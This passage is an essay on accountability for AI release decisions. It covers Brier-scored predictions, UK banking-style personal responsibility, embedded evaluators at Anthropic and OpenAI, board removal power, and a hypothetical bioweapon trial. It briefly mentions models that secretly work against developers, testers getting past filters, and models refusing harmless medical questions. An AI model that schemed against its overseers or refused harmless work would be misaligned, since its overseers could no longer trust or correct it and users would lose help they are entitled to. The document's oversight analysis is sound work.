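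Accountability worked best when people knew, before forming an opinion, that they would have to justify it, and when they didn't know what their audience thought. The audience also had to be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached their conclusions. Few of these conditions hold when a chief executive explains a release to directors eager for revenue two days before the launch.

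In an experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, students chose a product to invest in and then learned that it was doing badly. Those who expected to be judged on how they made their decisions put less extra money into the failing product than those who expected to be judged on the result. An executive whose reputation depends on a successful launch may similarly find it hard to cancel one. Thinking harder can also make judgement worse. In another experiment, people who were held accountable gave more weight to irrelevant details, apparently because they were trying to use all the information they had.

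Tetlock and colleagues later found an advantage in judging people by their results. In a ten-month forecasting tournament, they randomly assigned more than a thousand people to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither. People who answered for their accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those who answered for their reasoning shared more useful knowledge with others. People who answered for both got some of each benefit.

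Forecasters can learn from results because they answer many questions and soon find out whether they were right. Executives rarely get such feedback about catastrophes. If a careless executive has a 90% chance of ten safe releases in a row, as in the earlier example, and a careful one has a 99% chance, a director who began with no idea which kind the company had would afterwards put the chance that it had the careful one at

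0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 0.52.

That is barely better than a coin toss, but predictions about smaller events can be much more informative. Before each release, an executive could give the probability that outside testers will get past the model's filters within 100 hours. The tournament used Brier scores, which are based on the square of the error. If the executive says 20% and the testers fail, the error is 0.2 and the score is 0.04. If the testers succeed, the score is 0.64. After 30 such predictions, a board would have a fair idea of how far to trust the executive's probabilities. The board would still have to judge decisions about catastrophe by the quality of the reasoning.

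### Making one person responsible

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators found it hard to penalise senior bankers because they could say that a committee had decided or that nobody had told them. Since 2016, the senior managers regime has required banks to give each top manager a written statement of responsibilities. Regulators must approve each manager, and the bank must keep a map showing who is responsible for what. Admiral Rickover similarly insisted on a named person for every piece of work.

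If a bank breaks a regulatory requirement, regulators can penalise the manager responsible for that area, but only if they show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began. Making a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail is a separate criminal offence, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

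In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which failed and locked many customers out. In 2023 a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that the supplier running the system was ready. The regulator did not have to show that he wanted to hurt customers or knew that the system would fail. An AI regulator could treat a premature release similarly, by asking whether the person responsible for a model's filters had checked a contractor's assurance that they worked.

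The regime has produced few penalties of this kind, so it is hard to tell how much it deters. It also works only if there is a requirement that the company can break. The law could set a broad one, such as "take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm", which would leave executives their discretion but give the regulator something to enforce.

Military law has a harsher version of personal responsibility. General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded the Japanese forces in the Philippines when they massacred civilians in 1945. An American military commission sentenced him to death for failing to control his troops. The prosecution did not prove that he had ordered the killings, and the American attack had wrecked his communications. The US Supreme Court let the sentence stand. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, objecting that the Americans were punishing Yamashita for losing control of his army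 after they had done everything they could to break that control.

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, a military commander is responsible for subordinates' crimes if the commander had effective control over them, knew or should have known about the crimes, and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. For civilian superiors, the prosecution has to show that they knew about the crimes or "consciously disregarded" information clearly indicating them.

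These offences are far worse than a careless product launch, but the difference between the two standards also matters for AI. An executive who is liable only for known dangers has a reason to avoid finding out about them, and might cancel a worrying study. A "should have known" standard removes that incentive, but it is easier to apply unfairly, because a danger that nobody had noticed can seem obvious after a disaster.

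### Observers inside the companies

Reviewers need evidence that the decision-maker did not select. In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and compared them with the supervisors whom regulators place in large banks. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a reason for this kind of access. Outsiders used to test a model shortly before its release, but the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, when no outsiders were examining the model.

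METR's position at Anthropic has become stronger. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the company's August report using only the internal version, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. Anthropic asked for no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers had to trust that a harsher review would also have been published.

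Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced much wider access in October. Six METR employees could now work in the company's offices, and Anthropic gave up its veto over what they published, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that they received company equipment and could use internal tools.

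METR had already begun studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR saw more than it had expected.

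As *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out, Anthropic admitted in the private version of its August report that it might plausibly have exceeded the factor of 2 that the public version ruled out. Without METR's access, readers would not have known about that doubt.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced four groups of assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract work than oversight.

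| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks for the first study | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal data, tools and researchers | Selected models and training records, and pre-approved staff | A handful of models and selected tests and records |
| Publication | METR controls its conclusions | Two reports, but OpenAI must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently | Findings about released models only |
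| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |

All three evaluators can tell readers whether redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also promises to publish which access requests OpenAI refused. It says Transluce's access is not "employee-like", the phrase Altman had used. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That is a serious gap, because a company can use a dangerous model for months before releasing it. However, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

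Other researchers objected to the limits on assessors' access to employees and their conversations. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, which may discourage employees from sharing bad news. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen its arrangements with assessors.

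Redaction makes the evaluators' work less useful to everyone else. A British parliamentary committee asked to see the evidence that Anthropic had removed from METR's study. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify, but repeated that the evidence could help rivals. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and pointing out that a company can show evidence to a committee without publishing it.

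Byrne's request would let elected politicians check the evidence without helping Anthropic's rivals, if the committee could keep it secret. But secrecy also hinders science. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. An accountant can check a company's books against established standards, but an AI evaluator also has to exercise judgement, and other researchers can improve on that judgement only if they see the evidence.

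METR also lacks the power of American bank examiners, who have a legal right to see a bank's records and whose agencies can order the bank to change. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and because Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. Anthropic has already declined one outside test, choosing in September not to submit its latest model to a British government institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

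Gyges goes too far in treating the arrangement as a likely attempt to evade oversight, since METR has published findings that were awkward for the company. But legal authority would not remove the problem of close ties. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had missed the problems that led to the financial crisis. Beim found that they were too deferential to the banks, and staff told him that colleagues who worked inside a bank could come to adopt the bank's views. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would help, though each new team would have to learn how the company worked.

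### The power to remove the decision-maker

A board has more power over a chief executive than an evaluator does, because it can dismiss the executive and not just embarrass them. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Formally, the board was an unusually strong check, because it belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company and most of its members had no financial stake in the business.

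The directors told Microsoft, the largest investor, only just before the announcement, and gave almost no details afterwards. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them also had money at stake, because the company was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued it at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and only one of the four directors who had voted to remove him stayed on the board.

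A law firm hired by the new board reported in March 2024 that the old directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed his dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Directors who hear so little about the company will struggle to build a case against its chief executive. If the board had kept a record of specific times Altman misled them, and shown it to senior staff and investors on the first day, they might have kept more support. They might still have lost, because the employees could destroy most of the company's value by leaving, and the directors could not stop them.

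Anthropic gives a similar power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove a growing number of directors. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which gave directors chosen by the Trust a majority on the board. The trustees can't dismiss Amodei themselves, but the directors they choose could.

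No one has tested this power in a public dispute. Anthropic's staff could threaten to leave, just as OpenAI's did. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. That provision protects the company from trustees who act foolishly, but it also weakens the Trust when investors want a release and the trustees don't.

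A board can use a less drastic power than dismissing the chief executive. For example, under OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the California attorney general, the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. Employees are less likely to revolt over a delayed product than over a dismissal, so directors may be more willing to use this power.

### A release with disputed test results

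Some real disputes begin with an inconclusive test. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate long research projects, relying partly on trends and a little extra evidence from Anthropic.

Suppose a company has to judge a new model's biological weapons risk on similarly weak evidence. It gives 40 volunteers a laboratory task that a weapon-maker would have to master. Nine of the 20 who can use the model succeed, compared with five of the 20 who can use only the internet. The gap is 20 percentage points, but with so few people, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 9 points worse with the model to 49 points better. The company's scientists see no clear evidence of danger. An embedded evaluator replies that there is no clear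 evidence of safety either. The chief executive wants to release the model with filters.

| | Before the release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded reasons | A dated document gives both readings of the trial and explains why the company rejected alternatives | Reviewers judge those reasons and ignore any that the company thought of later |
| Scored predictions | The chief executive predicts how long the filters will withstand outside testers | The board scores the prediction |
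| Personal responsibility | One named manager answers for the trial and another for the filters | If the company breached a duty of care, a regulator asks whether each took reasonable steps |
| Embedded evaluators | They see the raw data and question the staff who ran the trial | They publish their view and say where redactions matter |
| Power of removal | Directors hear about the dispute from both sides | They can dismiss a chief executive who hid or misrepresented it |

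The written reasons would have to address the option of running a larger trial. If the company repeated the trial with 200 people in each group and found the same gap, the interval would narrow to between about 11 and 29 points, and it would be hard to dismiss the danger as chance. A chief executive who never considered this option would have made the same mistake as the officials who failed to consider airbags.

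Suppose instead that the chief executive did consider it, and concluded that a two-month delay would let a less careful rival take the lead. Those reasons might pass a test of the executive's reasoning, because such a test does not settle how much risk the public should bear to keep a company ahead. A legislature or regulator would have to decide that.

The document and the trial data would be the same whether or not someone later used the model in an attack, so a fair reviewer should reach the same conclusion about them in either case. After a year without an attack, the company will be tempted to treat the decision as proven right, while the public will be tempted to treat it as obviously reckless if an attack happens.

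Most of this would be voluntary today. No federal court reviews a company's reasons for releasing a model, and no American law holds a named AI executive accountable for a safeguard in the way that British rules hold bank managers accountable for their work. Illinois will require annual audits, but those will check whether a company followed its own framework.

### Defensive caution and box-ticking

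People who expect blame may protect themselves instead of the public. In a 1996 study of elderly heart patients, the economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found that hospital spending fell by 5% to 9% in American states that directly limited doctors' liability for malpractice. Deaths and serious complications did not noticeably increase. Much of the extra treatment in the other states apparently protected doctors from lawsuits without helping patients.

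An AI executive could be defensive in similar ways, for example by making a model refuse harmless medical questions or paying a consultant for a reassuring report. But unlike doctors who order too many tests, a company racing its rivals leans towards release rather than caution, so some fear of blame could bring its decisions closer to what the public would want. Officials are more likely to lean towards caution, so they should have to give reasons for blocking a model as well as for allowing one.

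Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Once managers know which documents will protect them, they can produce those documents without doing the thinking, so requiring more paperwork may not help. Lerner and Tetlock's findings suggest asking questions that managers can't predict. An evaluator could choose one safeguard at random, without telling the company beforehand which one, and ask the engineer who built it how it might fail.

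Fear of punishment can also keep people from reporting mistakes. To encourage reporting, American aviation regulators usually waive the penalty for a pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it to a NASA-run system within ten days, although the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. AI companies could promise the same protection to an engineer who reports a botched test, while still holding an executive responsible for ignoring the report.
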